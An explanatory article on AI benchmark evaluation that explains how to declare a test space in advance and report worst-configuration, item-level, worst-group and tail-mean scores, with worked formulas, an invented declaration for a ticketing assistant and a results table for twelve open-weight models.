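# Reporting worst-case scores over a declared test space in AI evaluation

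## What a worst-case score adds to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide on a release. The quoted score usually comes from running the test in only one way.

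In worst-case reporting, the evaluator lists, before scoring, conditions under which the system should still perform, such as other wordings of the same question or another order of the answer options. The evaluator then runs the test under those conditions and publishes the lowest score beside the benchmark score. The gap between the two helps a reader judge how far to rely on the benchmark score. Many papers include parts of this practice, but the field has no agreed standard or settled name for the whole.

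### How a benchmark produces one score

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, has 1,319 items in its test set. To score a language model, software called a harness turns each item into a prompt, runs the model to get a reply, extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the answer key. A model that gets 1,229 of the 1,319 items right has an accuracy of 93.18%.

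The designers of a benchmark fix the items and the answer key but leave much of the rest to the evaluator. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) lists what stays open in a multiple-choice benchmark: the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the evaluator reads the answer from generated text or from the probability the model gives each option. A complete set of these choices is a configuration. The headline score is the single figure that a developer or benchmark publishes, and the configuration that produced it is the reference configuration.

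Some of these choices seem minor but can change the score greatly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Verma ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on GSM8K and changed only the maximum reply length, measured in tokens (words or word fragments). An eight-token limit cut off every reply, so the model scored 0.08%, or one problem out of 1,319. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. Verma also applied three different rules for extracting the answer to one fixed set of replies. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, and the highest came from taking the last number in each reply.

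Evaluators can agree on what a model answered and still score it differently. Some cybersecurity benchmarks, for example, ask which group carried out an attack, and an evaluator may or may not give partial credit for naming a related group. On those tasks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports score differences of up to 70 percentage points between defensible scoring rules.

The harness does more when the system under test is an agent, a language model that acts through tools. It assembles each prompt from the task and the history so far, passes on the tool calls, handles errors, compresses the history as it grows and stops the run after some number of steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardised harness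 and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By comparison, papers often present a gain of two to four points between models as a meaningful advance.

Not every open choice matters this much. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three prompts on 15 models. On one measure of similarity to a reference text, the most specific prompt raised the mean score by 0.028 over the most generic one, while the best and worst models differed by 0.121. Models in the middle of the table moved by as many as ten ranks because their scores were so close, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Evaluators have to measure the size of the effect in each case.

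A headline score also doesn't show where it falls in the range of scores the model could have received. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison, with the same models' scores under many other prompts. The BGE models' published scores on several tasks were near the bottom of their range, while Qwen3's published score on MIRACL, a retrieval task, was near the top.

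### The lowest score over a stated set

Suppose a bus company advertises a 25-minute journey from a suburb to the railway station. A passenger with a train to catch also wants to know how long the slowest weekday morning journey takes. If it takes 50 minutes, the passenger would be unwise to plan around the advertised time, even though it may be accurate.

A worst-case score is the lowest score across the declared test space, which is the set of configurations, variants, groups of items or attacks that the evaluator fixes in writing before scoring. A variant is a changed version of an item, with a stated rule for what its correct answer should be, usually the same as the original's. A stress test is any test under conditions chosen to reveal weaknesses that the standard test set does not show. Testers can run one without a declared space by trying things until the system fails, but they then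 have a list of failures and no defined minimum score.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of variants. One GSM8K problem gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total, which is 188 mm. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, answers correctly, and still does when the problem opens with "Would you be so kind" or when the bookshelf is in an artist's studio. When the rewording turns the problem into a chain of smaller questions, Phi-4 replies that it lacks the information. A second language model had checked all the rewordings and discarded those that changed the answer. Its instructions allowed "half an hour" to replace "30 minutes", but not "72 hours" to replace "8 days".

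Phi-4 solved 93.4% of 500 GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2% in both the original wording and every variant, and 99.2% in at least one wording. The 38.2% figure needs some caution because language models wrote the variants, checked them and marked the answers. When Thakur and colleagues used other models in those roles, the average share of problems on which a rewording made a model fail shifted by up to 11.9 points, though the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed. They did not measure how often people would agree with the automatic checks, so faulty variants may account for part of the drop from 93.4%.

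"Worst case" can also refer to more than one figure. Parupudi ran 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 configurations. Gemma4-31b, which led under the reference configuration, scored 88.0% there and 30.6% under its least favourable configuration. The 30.6% is its worst-configuration score, the lowest average under any single configuration. The model answered only about 4% of the items correctly under all 26 configurations, which is its item-level worst-case score. Parupudi calls this stricter figure "robust accuracy", while Thakur and colleagues label the same kind of count "Worst". Readers could easily mistake one figure for the other if a report doesn't define which it uses.

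### Why the evaluator must declare the space

A worst-case score is meaningful only for the set of conditions it was taken over. As the evaluator adds conditions, the minimum can only fall or stay the same. Over all possible inputs it is usually zero, and therefore useless, because for almost any item someone can find a prompt on which the model fails, for example by deleting half the question.

In Verma's experiment with reply lengths, Qwen3-8B's worst-configuration score depends heavily on which token limits the test space includes. The harness will run with an eight-token limit, and a space that included it would give the model a score of 0.08%. That score reflects the length limit and is almost no evidence of the model's ability at arithmetic. Of the limits Verma tried, only 512 and 1,024 tokens let nearly all replies finish. Over a space with just those two, the worst-configuration score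 is 92.04%. Both minimums are correct for their sets, but publishing either one alone would mislead readers.

Research on image recognition ran into the same difficulty earlier. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes that an adversary without constraints may replace an image with any other image. If the adversary substitutes a photograph of a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct, whatever the original showed.

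Parupudi limited the test space to configurations that a reasonable evaluator might use. Four prompt formats in six option orders give 24 configurations, and two formats scored by probability bring the total to 26. All of them appear in published evaluation set-ups, and Parupudi built none of them to break a model. An honest evaluator could therefore have obtained any low score within such a grid by accident, whereas a low score in a space of deliberate attacks would be evidence of what a determined opponent can achieve.

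An evaluator who chooses the test space after seeing the scores can leave out the configuration that lowered a favoured model's score, or add conditions until a rival's score drops sharply. If the evaluator declares the space in writing beforehand, readers can check for both.

### Maximin, robust optimisation and adversarial robustness

Judging an option by its worst outcome is an old idea in decision theory. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule between 1939 and 1950 for decisions under severe uncertainty. For each available decision, the rule looks up the worst payoff across the possible states of the world, and it then selects the decision whose worst payoff is highest. With *d* for a decision, *s* for a state in the set *S*, and *f* for the payoff, the rule solves

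$$\max_{d}\ \min_{s \in S}\ f(d,s).$$

The rule needs only the set *S*, not probabilities. If a tram always takes 35 minutes to the station and a bus takes 25 minutes on most days but 50 on the worst, a maximin passenger chooses the tram, even though it is ten minutes slower on most days. A worst-case benchmark score corresponds to the inner half of the formula, where the system is given and the evaluator looks for the minimum over the declared space. The outer half applies only when someone chooses between systems by comparing their minimums.

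Robust optimisation turned this way of thinking into a field of applied mathematics. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, survey methods that describe uncertainty by a set of possible values, the uncertainty set, instead of a probability distribution. A solution must satisfy its constraints for every value in the set. Their opening example is an investor who divides money between ten risky assets and cash and wants to avoid a loss for every combination of returns in the set. As a rough rule, a bigger set lowers both the investor's expected return and the chance of losing money.

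The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Bertsimas and colleagues built three kinds of set from the same 300 monthly returns. One kind tended to produce overcautious portfolios when the historical data were exactly right, but gave the most stable results when the researchers changed the data by one or two per cent. The best set for the investor depended on how far the future would differ from the record, which the optimisation could not determine.

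Machine learning adopted the approach for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the defence as a problem in robust optimisation. It first specifies the attacks the model should resist, as a set of allowed changes to each input. The attacker looks for the change in that set that does the most damage, and training adjusts the model to keep this worst damage small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers commonly let the attacker shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255 on the same scale.

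Such limits make the worst case well defined but not easy to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that random sampling does not work for a worst case. One disastrous input among a million barely changes the mean, and a random sample will probably miss it. An evaluator can run all 26 of Parupudi's configurations and take the lowest score, but nobody can run every possible rewording of a mathematics problem, so a minimum over rewordings is only the lowest score found so far.

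### Average performance, worst performance and credibility

An average measures how well a system does across the items under the reference configuration, which may be all a user needs when errors do little harm and the user controls the prompt. A worst-case score measures how badly the system can do within the stated limits. This matters more when strangers choose the wording or when someone is looking for weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent difficulties of current benchmarking and auditing.

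The credibility of a headline score depends on how well the evidence supports expecting it to hold under the conditions it is claimed to cover. A weaker model can have the more credible score. In Parupudi's reference ranking of 12 models, Llama3.1-8b came tenth with 64.1%, and its lowest score in any configuration was 45.8%. Gemma4-31b came first with 88.0%, but its lowest was 30.6%. Anyone who expects the harness to change has more reason to trust Llama3.1-8b's 64.1% than Gemma4-31b's 88.0%.

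A small drop from the benchmark score to the worst-case score does not by itself make the benchmark score credible, because a benchmark can mislead in ways that changing the wording or format does not expose. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a decision. One is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, so they can tune a model to the test. Such a model might keep its score across every configuration in the test space and still do poorly on new problems.

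Other failures appear only in conditions that the tests leave out. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models fine-tuned for a warm or empathetic tone. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A worst-case score would have shown the difference only if the declared space had included conversations in which these errors occur.

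## Declaring the test space before the test

Before running any tests, the evaluator writes a declaration that fixes the contents of the test space. The evaluator starts with the claim under test, lists the conditions that may vary, sets a rule for admitting variants, sets the limits of the test, and names the reference configuration. The evaluator then freezes and dates the document.

### From a claim to a list of conditions

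The claim comes first because it determines which conditions belong in the test space. A claim like "The system is good at legal research" doesn't specify what to vary or measure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes an Ontario law firm that wants an AI application to draft research memos. The firm's claim specifies a frozen version of the application, a lawyer's review of each draft, and one type of request, which is whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable. It also requires the probability of a substantive defect in a reviewed memo to be below 3%, so test results could contradict the claim.

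The evaluator then lists the axes, the features of the test that may differ from run to run. For a language model, these usually include the wording, answer format, option order, scoring rule and random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a reply. For an agent, they should also include tool faults, such as a search that times out. The list may also include different groups of users, or an attacker with a stated budget, such as 100 attempts per item.

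Reynolds uses the term "defeaters" for differences that could undermine a claim. Reynolds expects evaluators to justify each one using earlier failures, knowledge of the field, evidence about how the system works or the concerns of the people affected. The law firm's list of defeaters includes an updated legal database, new instructions for the reviewing lawyers and irrelevant cases among the search results. A heading such as "context" would be too vague to test.

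Each axis multiplies the number of configurations, so eight axes with four settings each give 65,536. Changing one axis at a time from the reference configuration takes only 25 runs, but it misses failures that occur only when two axes change together, such as an unfamiliar option order in an unfamiliar format. The declaration should state which design the evaluator chose. When user groups have their own test items, as they often do, the result is a worst-group score and needs its own line in the report.

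### Three rules for admitting variants

An admission rule decides whether a proposed variant or configuration may enter the space. It also determines what the lowest score is evidence of.

Under a meaning-preserving rule, the evaluator admits a change only if the correct answer stays the same, or changes in a way the evaluator can state in advance. In the law-firm example, the tester inserts legally irrelevant court cases on a similar topic near the top of the search results. The correct legal answer doesn't change, so the memo's conclusion shouldn't either. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) describes an automatic check that removes impossible cases from tests of a public-health chatbot, such as a person who is immune to measles without vaccination or exposure. The check catches contradictions but cannot confirm that a reworded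 question still has its original answer, so a person or a second model has to work through the variant. A high minimum score under this rule supports the claim that the system responds to the content of a question rather than its form.

The evaluator may instead admit any configuration that an honest evaluator could defend without knowing the scores. Parupudi's grid followed this principle, since every setting in it had already appeared in published evaluations. The evaluator can therefore settle most disputes by pointing to a published harness or to the developer's own instructions. This rule excludes the eight-token reply limit in Verma's experiment, because nobody trying to measure arithmetic would cut off every answer. The minimum over such a space supports the claim that another competent team that stays within the listed settings should not get a much lower score.

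An adversarial rule admits anything an attacker could do within a budget, such as a limit on queries, characters changed or hours of computing time. The evaluator has to write down a threat model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. A variant doesn't have to resemble anything an ordinary user would write, but there must still be a right way to respond to it. The resulting score supports a claim about attackers of that strength, and only to the extent that the evaluator searched as hard as they would.

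Evaluators should declare a separate space for each of these rules and report a minimum for each space. If twelve ordinary configurations and one strong attack share a space, the attack will probably produce the lowest score, and a reader who only wants to know about ordinary use will learn very little.

### Limits, reference configuration and date

The evaluator fixes the range of each axis. For example, four answer options have 24 possible orders, and the declaration must state which orders the test uses or how they are drawn. The declaration also sets the number of items. Reynolds's law firm takes 200 recent requests of each of two types, with no more than one from any client's file, so that good results on the easier type cannot hide poor results on the harder one. Asking for more drafts on the same request would measure how much the drafts vary, but it would not increase the number of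 requests tested.

An evaluator runs every test in a small space, but in a large one states the search procedure, its settings, the number of attempts and the stopping point. Owotogbe and colleagues add that auditors should explain any departure from a tool's default settings, and should narrow their conclusion if a lack of time or computing power reduces the testing.

Exclusions need reasons and careful wording. Hollek and colleagues' example chatbot answers questions about measles, and advice on other diseases is outside its scope. A question about pneumonia still belongs in the test, because the chatbot is supposed to decline it.

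Some planned runs may never happen. Hollek and colleagues measure this with coverage, the weighted share of the declared criteria that the evaluators actually judged:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{judged criteria}} w(a)}{\sum_{\text{all criteria}} w(a)}$$

Here *w(a)* is the weight that experts give to criterion *a* based on how much harm a failure would do. If one criterion has a weight of 3 and two others have a weight of 1 each, judging only the heaviest gives 60% coverage. Coverage is reported separately from the pass rate because a system could pass every test it received while most of the space went untested. Missing runs matter even more for a minimum. The lowest of ten scores in a space of twelve configurations is only an upper limit on the true minimum, since either of the two untested configurations could score lower.

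The evaluator also names the reference configuration at this stage. If it belongs to the space, the worst-configuration score can never be higher than the headline score. An evaluator who named it afterwards could shrink the gap between the two scores by choosing a low-scoring reference or widen it by choosing a high-scoring one. If a developer has published a headline score without enough detail to repeat it, the evaluator has to choose a reference, run it, and report both the published score and the new one.

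Finally, the evaluator dates the document, gives it a version number and leaves a copy with someone who has no stake in the result. The evaluator records any later changes as dated amendments. Reynolds treats any unplanned analysis as exploratory, so the evaluator needs fresh data to confirm it. Reynolds concedes that freezing the document does not remove all discretion. Someone must still decide whether a borderline citation is wrong, or what to do when one request produces two outputs.

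### Existing templates for a declaration

Reynolds combines many of these decisions in a "projectibility declaration". A result is projectible if the evidence justifies extending it from the observed cases to a stated set of new ones. The evaluator works through ten steps and fills in a record with thirteen fields before opening the final test data.

| Field | What the evaluator records | Use in a worst-case report |
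|---|---|---|
| Source observations | Results already in hand | Headline score and its origin |
| Target | New cases the claim covers | The claim |
| Object | Exact system or workflow | Model version, prompt and tools |
| Unit and population | What one observation is, and how cases enter | Items and groups |
| Conditions | Settings during the run | Axes and their ranges |
| Outcome and loss | What counts as a failure or cost | Scoring rule, including unreadable replies |
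| Period | Dates and versions | How long the result applies |
| Defeaters | Differences that could upset the claim | Reasons for choosing the axes |
| Evidence design | A test matched to each difference | Admission rule and search method |
| Decision rule | Results that support, defeat or fail to settle the claim | Lowest acceptable score |
| Interface | How the claim connects to neighbouring claims | Only if another claim builds on the score |
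| Transmission | Dependence and uncertainty that carry over to the next claim | Only if another claim builds on the score |
| Update trigger | Events that reopen the claim | When to repeat the test |

A worst-case report always needs eleven of the thirteen. The other two, interface and transmission, are needed only when somebody combines the score with another result, for example by multiplying a system's error rate by the share of errors that human reviewers miss. Reynolds shows how that calculation can go wrong even when both figures are correct. If the best systems mostly make the kind of error that reviewers overlook, an average miss rate will make their reviewed work look safer than it is.

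The record needs two more fields, one for a reference configuration and one for the kind of worst-case score the evaluator will report. It is also untried. Reynolds made up the law firm's results as an illustration, and says that researchers still need to compare evaluations with and without such an audit.

Owotogbe and colleagues approached the same problem through the auditing literature. They reviewed 74 studies, derived 43 requirements for robustness audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Their requirement on scope has seven parts: the claim, the system boundary, the types of disturbance, the failure modes, the deployment contexts, the assumptions, and the exclusions with reasons. A worst-case report needs all seven. Evaluators should define the system boundary with particular care because it determines whether a fault in a search index or an outside service counts against the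 system. When they list the failure modes, they must also decide whether a refusal, a wrong answer and a crash should count equally.

Practitioners mostly agreed with the list, and 81% of ratings were favourable in the category that contains the scope requirement. But 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits. The evidence so far supports using the list only as a check for omissions.

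### Choosing the space after seeing the scores

In Parupudi's grid, Gemma4-31b has the higher reference score, but Llama3.1-8b has the higher minimum. An evaluator who had seen the results could therefore pick configurations that favoured either model and call them a reasonable test.

In the law-firm example, which uses made-up results, reviewers find one defective memo in 200 under ordinary search and two in 200 when the search results include irrelevant cases. The firm's rule requires the upper 95% confidence bound to be below 3%. The bound for the altered search is 3.11%, so the claim about that condition remains unresolved. If the firm pooled the two conditions afterwards, it would have three defects in 400 memos and a bound of about 1.9%, so the system would appear to pass. Reynolds rules this out because the pooled figure does not measure performance under the altered search.

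An evaluator can also rescue a failed claim by narrowing it to cover only the cases that succeeded. A narrower claim is legitimate if the declaration named it as a fallback, but otherwise it needs a new test.

### Training on a declared space

Developers can use a published declaration to decide what to train on. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for every model, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place on a leaderboard. They borrowed a model of election bribery from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. They treated each task as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a task as a bribe that moves the developer's model up that voter's ranking.

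If a leaderboard ranks models by average score, the best strategy is to start with the tasks that have the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 24 tasks, so it needs 120 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 50, 55 and 60 on its three weakest tasks and training raises each to 100, it gains 135 points, which is enough. Training on only the weakest two would add 95.

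Gordienko and colleagues ran the calculation on two real leaderboards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, ranking by average score let half of the 22 models reach the top by training on 16 subjects or fewer. The median rose to 44.5 subjects under mean win rate, which averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each subject. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with scores for 4,507 models, the medians were 13 tasks under average scores and 22 under mean win rate. A drawback of mean win rate is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

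The calculation assumes that training produces a perfect score on each chosen task and does not lower scores on other tasks. Leaked test data often help less than that, so a real developer might have to train on more tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues did not examine rankings by lowest score, but under their assumptions, a developer would have to train on every task where its model scores below the highest minimum among its rivals to draw level. If that minimum were 60 in the example above, training on the two weakest tasks would be enough. Ranking by the worst case therefore does not automatically protect against such training. Configurations may be even easier to train for than separate tasks because they share the same items, so learning an item in one format may raise the score in every configuration.

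Practising on declared conditions can be legitimate. A developer who trains a model to answer equally well in all 24 option orders has made it better for its users. Learning particular test items undermines the test, because a memorised answer is usually also correct for reworded versions of the item.

The evaluator can therefore publish the rules and the program that generates the test, but seal the items and variants until scoring is over. If the evaluator also publishes a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, readers can check later that nobody swapped the contents. Hollek and colleagues' method suits this arrangement because it fixes the set of possible prompts and the criteria for judging replies, so another team can draw new prompts and repeat the evaluation on the same terms. Reynolds also recommends keeping one whole type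 of alteration out of development, to test whether a system copes with a change its makers did not prepare for. While the file is sealed, outsiders cannot look for faulty variants, and once it is public, developers can train on it.

Sealing does not fix a test space that was easy from the start, so someone other than the developer has to set the conditions. Hollek and colleagues require the organisation that runs a formal audit to be separate from the one under test. Yet their procedure gives the final sign-off on the scope to the tested organisation's own experts, and in the measles example those experts come from the company building the chatbot. A company with that power could refuse a difficult test. A safer arrangement would let the developer point out errors in a draft and leave the decision to the evaluator or the customer.

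An outside evaluator may know less about the system than its makers do, and may depend on them for money. Owotogbe and colleagues want audits to disclose who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the auditor helped build the system. Readers should compare worst-case scores only between systems tested over the same space.

### A declaration for an invented system

FareHelp is an invented system that answers railway station staff's questions about ticket rules. Before testing it with 400 items in 12 configurations, an outside evaluator writes the following declaration.

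1. Claim: FareHelp version 3.2 answers at least 75% of staff questions about ticket rules correctly under each configuration in item 3.
2. Items: 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The evaluator wrote them for this test from a random sample of last year's staff enquiries and has not published them.
3. Configurations: three wordings (original, plain English, formal), two option orders (as written, reversed) and two answer formats (letter only, brief reasoning followed by a letter). All combinations make 12.
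4. Admission rule: two ticketing specialists answer every reworded question independently. The evaluator rewrites any question on which either specialist departs from the answer key, and freezes the set only when all 400 items pass in all three wordings. The option orders and answer formats must already appear in published evaluations.
5. Reference configuration: original wording, options as written, letter only. This produces the headline score.
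6. Search: the evaluator runs every configuration once on every item, with the same random seed, for a total of 4,800 replies.
7. Scoring: a reply is correct if its final letter matches the key. Refusals and unreadable replies count as wrong.
8. Worst-case scores: the main figure is the worst-configuration score. The report also gives the item-level worst-case score, the share of items FareHelp answers correctly in all 12 configurations.
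9. Decision rule: the claim holds if the 95% confidence interval for the worst-configuration score lies entirely at or above 75%, and fails if the interval lies entirely below 75%. Any other result leaves it unresolved. The attached analysis script allows for the fact that the evaluator picks out the lowest of 12 scores.
10. Missing runs: the evaluator repeats a crashed run once. If it crashes again, the report lists that configuration as untested and gives no minimum for the full space.
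11. Exclusions: other languages, because the staff interface is in English; failures of the search tool, because the railway tests those separately; and deliberate attacks, because only logged-in staff have access. The result is no evidence about any of these.
12. Sealing: the evaluator publishes the rewording rules and a hash of the test file now, and the file itself after scoring.
13. Independence: the railway pays the evaluator, who has never worked on FareHelp. The developer commented on a draft of this declaration but had no vote on it and has not seen the items.
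14. Period: the result applies for six months. A new model version, a changed prompt or a revision of the ticket rules ends it earlier.
15. Freeze: version 1.0, 1 October 2026, before the first run. The railway's audit office holds a copy.

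## Computing the worst-case score

After the last run, the evaluator has a table of results with a row for each configuration and a column for each item. The entry *s(i, c)* is 1 if the system answered item *i* correctly under configuration *c*, and 0 otherwise. To compute a worst-case score, the evaluator reduces this table to one number by taking averages and minimums, and the result depends on which comes first.

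The invented table below has five items and four configurations. Configuration 1 is the reference.

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lowest entry in the column | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The headline score is 0.8, and the mean over all four configurations is 0.7.

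### Four scores from one table

For a test with *n* items, the average score under configuration *c* is

$$a(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(i,c).$$

The worst-configuration score is the lowest of these averages:

$$W_{\text{config}} = \min_{c}\ a(c).$$

In the example, configurations 3 and 4 tie for the minimum, so the worst-configuration score is 0.6.

For the item-level worst-case score, the evaluator takes the minimum first, separately for each item, and averages afterwards:

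$$W_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{c}\ s(i,c).$$

The system answers only item D correctly under all four configurations, so this score is 0.2.

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same score, under the name "worst accuracy", for multiple-choice tests that reorder the options. The reason given is that two very different models can have the same average. A model with an average accuracy of 0.5 over many option orders might always get the same half of the questions right, or it might have an even chance on every question each time. The item-level worst-case score is 0.5 in the first case and close to zero in the second.

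The worst-group score compares groups of items under one configuration, normally the reference *c*₀. If *G* is the list of groups in the declaration and |*g*| is the number of items in group *g*, then

$$W_{\text{group}} = \min_{g \in G}\ \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} s(i,c_0).$$

Suppose items A, B and C are about fares and items D and E are about refunds. Under configuration 1 the system scores 1.0 on fares and 0.5 on refunds, so the worst-group score is 0.5. An evaluator can also declare a minimum over every pairing of group and configuration.

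The tail mean averages several of the worst results. With *m* configurations sorted from the lowest average *a*₍₁₎ to the highest *a*₍ₘ₎, the tail mean over the worst *k* is

$$T_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{(j)}.$$

In the example, the tail mean is 0.6 for the worst half of the configurations and 0.67 for the worst three. With *k* = 1 the formula gives the worst-configuration score, and with *k* = *m* it gives the ordinary mean. The evaluator can also apply the formula to groups or items, and should report which results the tail mean includes and what fraction of them.

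### Why the item-level score can't be higher

An item's lowest result is never higher than its result under any particular configuration. If the evaluator averages over the items, the same holds for the averages: the item-level score is at most *a(c)*, whichever configuration *c* is. It is therefore at most the smallest *a(c)*, which is the worst-configuration score:

$$W_{\text{item}} \le W_{\text{config}}.$$

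The worst-configuration score is the score the system would get if an opponent who wanted it to fail had to pick one configuration for the whole test. For the item-level score, the opponent can pick a new configuration for each item, so the score is always at least as bad.

The worst-configuration and item-level scores are equal only if a single configuration produces every failure found across the test space. At the other extreme, the model fails on entirely different items under each configuration, so the failures add up. For example, if each of 24 option orders makes a model fail a different 1% of the items, the worst-configuration score is 99% and the item-level score is 76%. A large difference between the two scores therefore shows that the model fails on different items under different configurations, which neither score shows on its own.

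Many real deployments lie between these extremes. In the invented FareHelp system, the software would fix the answer format for everybody, while each member of staff would choose the wording of a question. For such a case the evaluator can take the minimum over wordings *w* for each item, average over the items, and then take the minimum over formats *f*:

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \min_{w}\ s(i,f,w).$$

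If configurations 1 and 2 in the example share one format and configurations 3 and 4 share another, the system answers three items correctly under both wordings in the first format and two items in the second. The mixed score is 0.4, between the item-level score of 0.2 and the worst-configuration score of 0.6.

### Matching the score to the decision

The worst-configuration score suits a buyer who will run the system under one configuration but does not yet know which. It also suits anyone comparing published results from several laboratories, since each laboratory will have used one harness for the whole test. The item-level score is better when conditions change from one question to the next and the operator cannot control them.

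A worst-group score suits a decision that affects people differently, or one that involves distinct types of request, like the law firm's two. When the test measures a dangerous capability, the evaluator looks for the highest score in the space, not the lowest.

The tail mean is useful when the single lowest result could be an outlier. Suppose one system scores 0.80 in nine configurations and 0.30 in the tenth, and another scores 0.80 in five and 0.40 in the other five. The second system has the better worst-configuration score, 0.40 against 0.30, but the tail mean over the worst five configurations is 0.70 for the first system and 0.40 for the second. Someone who can avoid the one bad configuration should prefer the first system, while someone who can't choose the configuration and couldn't tolerate a score of 0.30 should prefer the second.

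### Finding the minimum for each model

Evaluators have to search the space again for each system, rather than reuse one bad prompt, because the worst prompt varies from model to model. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared which of several equivalent prompts was worst for each model. The results overlapped so little that a given model's worst prompt was almost impossible to predict without running the model.

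Evaluators can sometimes search less of the test space. Goliakova and colleagues ran ten models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, on 17 tasks in every possible option order. With four options, only four of the 24 orders are rotations, which move every option along by the same number of places. The item-level score over the rotations closely tracked how often a model changed its answer across all the orders, with an *R*² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Evaluators can therefore use rotations to identify unstable models with fewer runs, but rotations do not give the score for the full space, which may be lower.

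A model that samples its words at random can score differently on repeated runs of the same configuration, so the worst-case score depends on how those runs are combined. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), a study of undergraduate thermodynamics questions, ran 17 prompts three times each, and the averages for the prompts ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The standard deviation was about 0.05 for a single run and about 0.03 for a three-run average, so the range is too wide to be mostly noise. The worst-configuration score is 0.36, the lowest three-run average. A minimum over all 51 single runs would reflect unlucky sampling as well as the effect of the prompt. Some agent benchmarks deliberately use a stricter rule and count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all *k* runs, so a report should state which rule it follows.

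### Results from the fragility grid

In August 2026, Parupudi published one of the most complete tables of this kind, called the "fragility grid". It has one result for every combination of 12 open-weight models, 3,679 items and 26 non-adversarial configurations. The models come from four families and have 3 to 70 billion parameters. The items are all multiple-choice, with 1,000 each from ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the ending of a short text) and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

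The headline scores in the table below come from the reference configuration, which uses lettered options in their original order and reads the answer from the model's reply.

| Rank by headline | Model | Headline score | Worst-configuration score | Item-level worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 3.7% |
| 2 | Llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 19.6% |
| 3 | Gemma4-26b-a4b | 82.5% | 30.2% | 2.9% |
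| 4 | Qwen3-30b-a3b | 82.2% | 51.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 | Gemma4-12b | 80.0% | 28.4% | 6.2% |
| 6 | Qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 21.5% |
| 7 | Qwen3-32b | 79.9% | 38.0% | 4.8% |
| 8 | Qwen3-4b | 74.7% | 39.8% | 9.5% |
| 9 | Gemma4-e4b | 69.9% | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| 10 | Llama3.1-8b | 64.1% | 45.8% | 15.8% |
| 11 | Mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 12.2% |
| 12 | Llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 39.5% | 10.0% |

Qwen3-14b has the highest worst-configuration score, 55.9%, but is only sixth by headline score. Gemma4-31b falls from first by headline score to ninth by worst configuration, and the four Gemma models have the four lowest minimums. Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-32b are tied on the headline score, but their minimums are almost 18 points apart. Ranking by item-level score gives the same top three, in the same order, as ranking by worst configuration, although the item-level scores are far lower.

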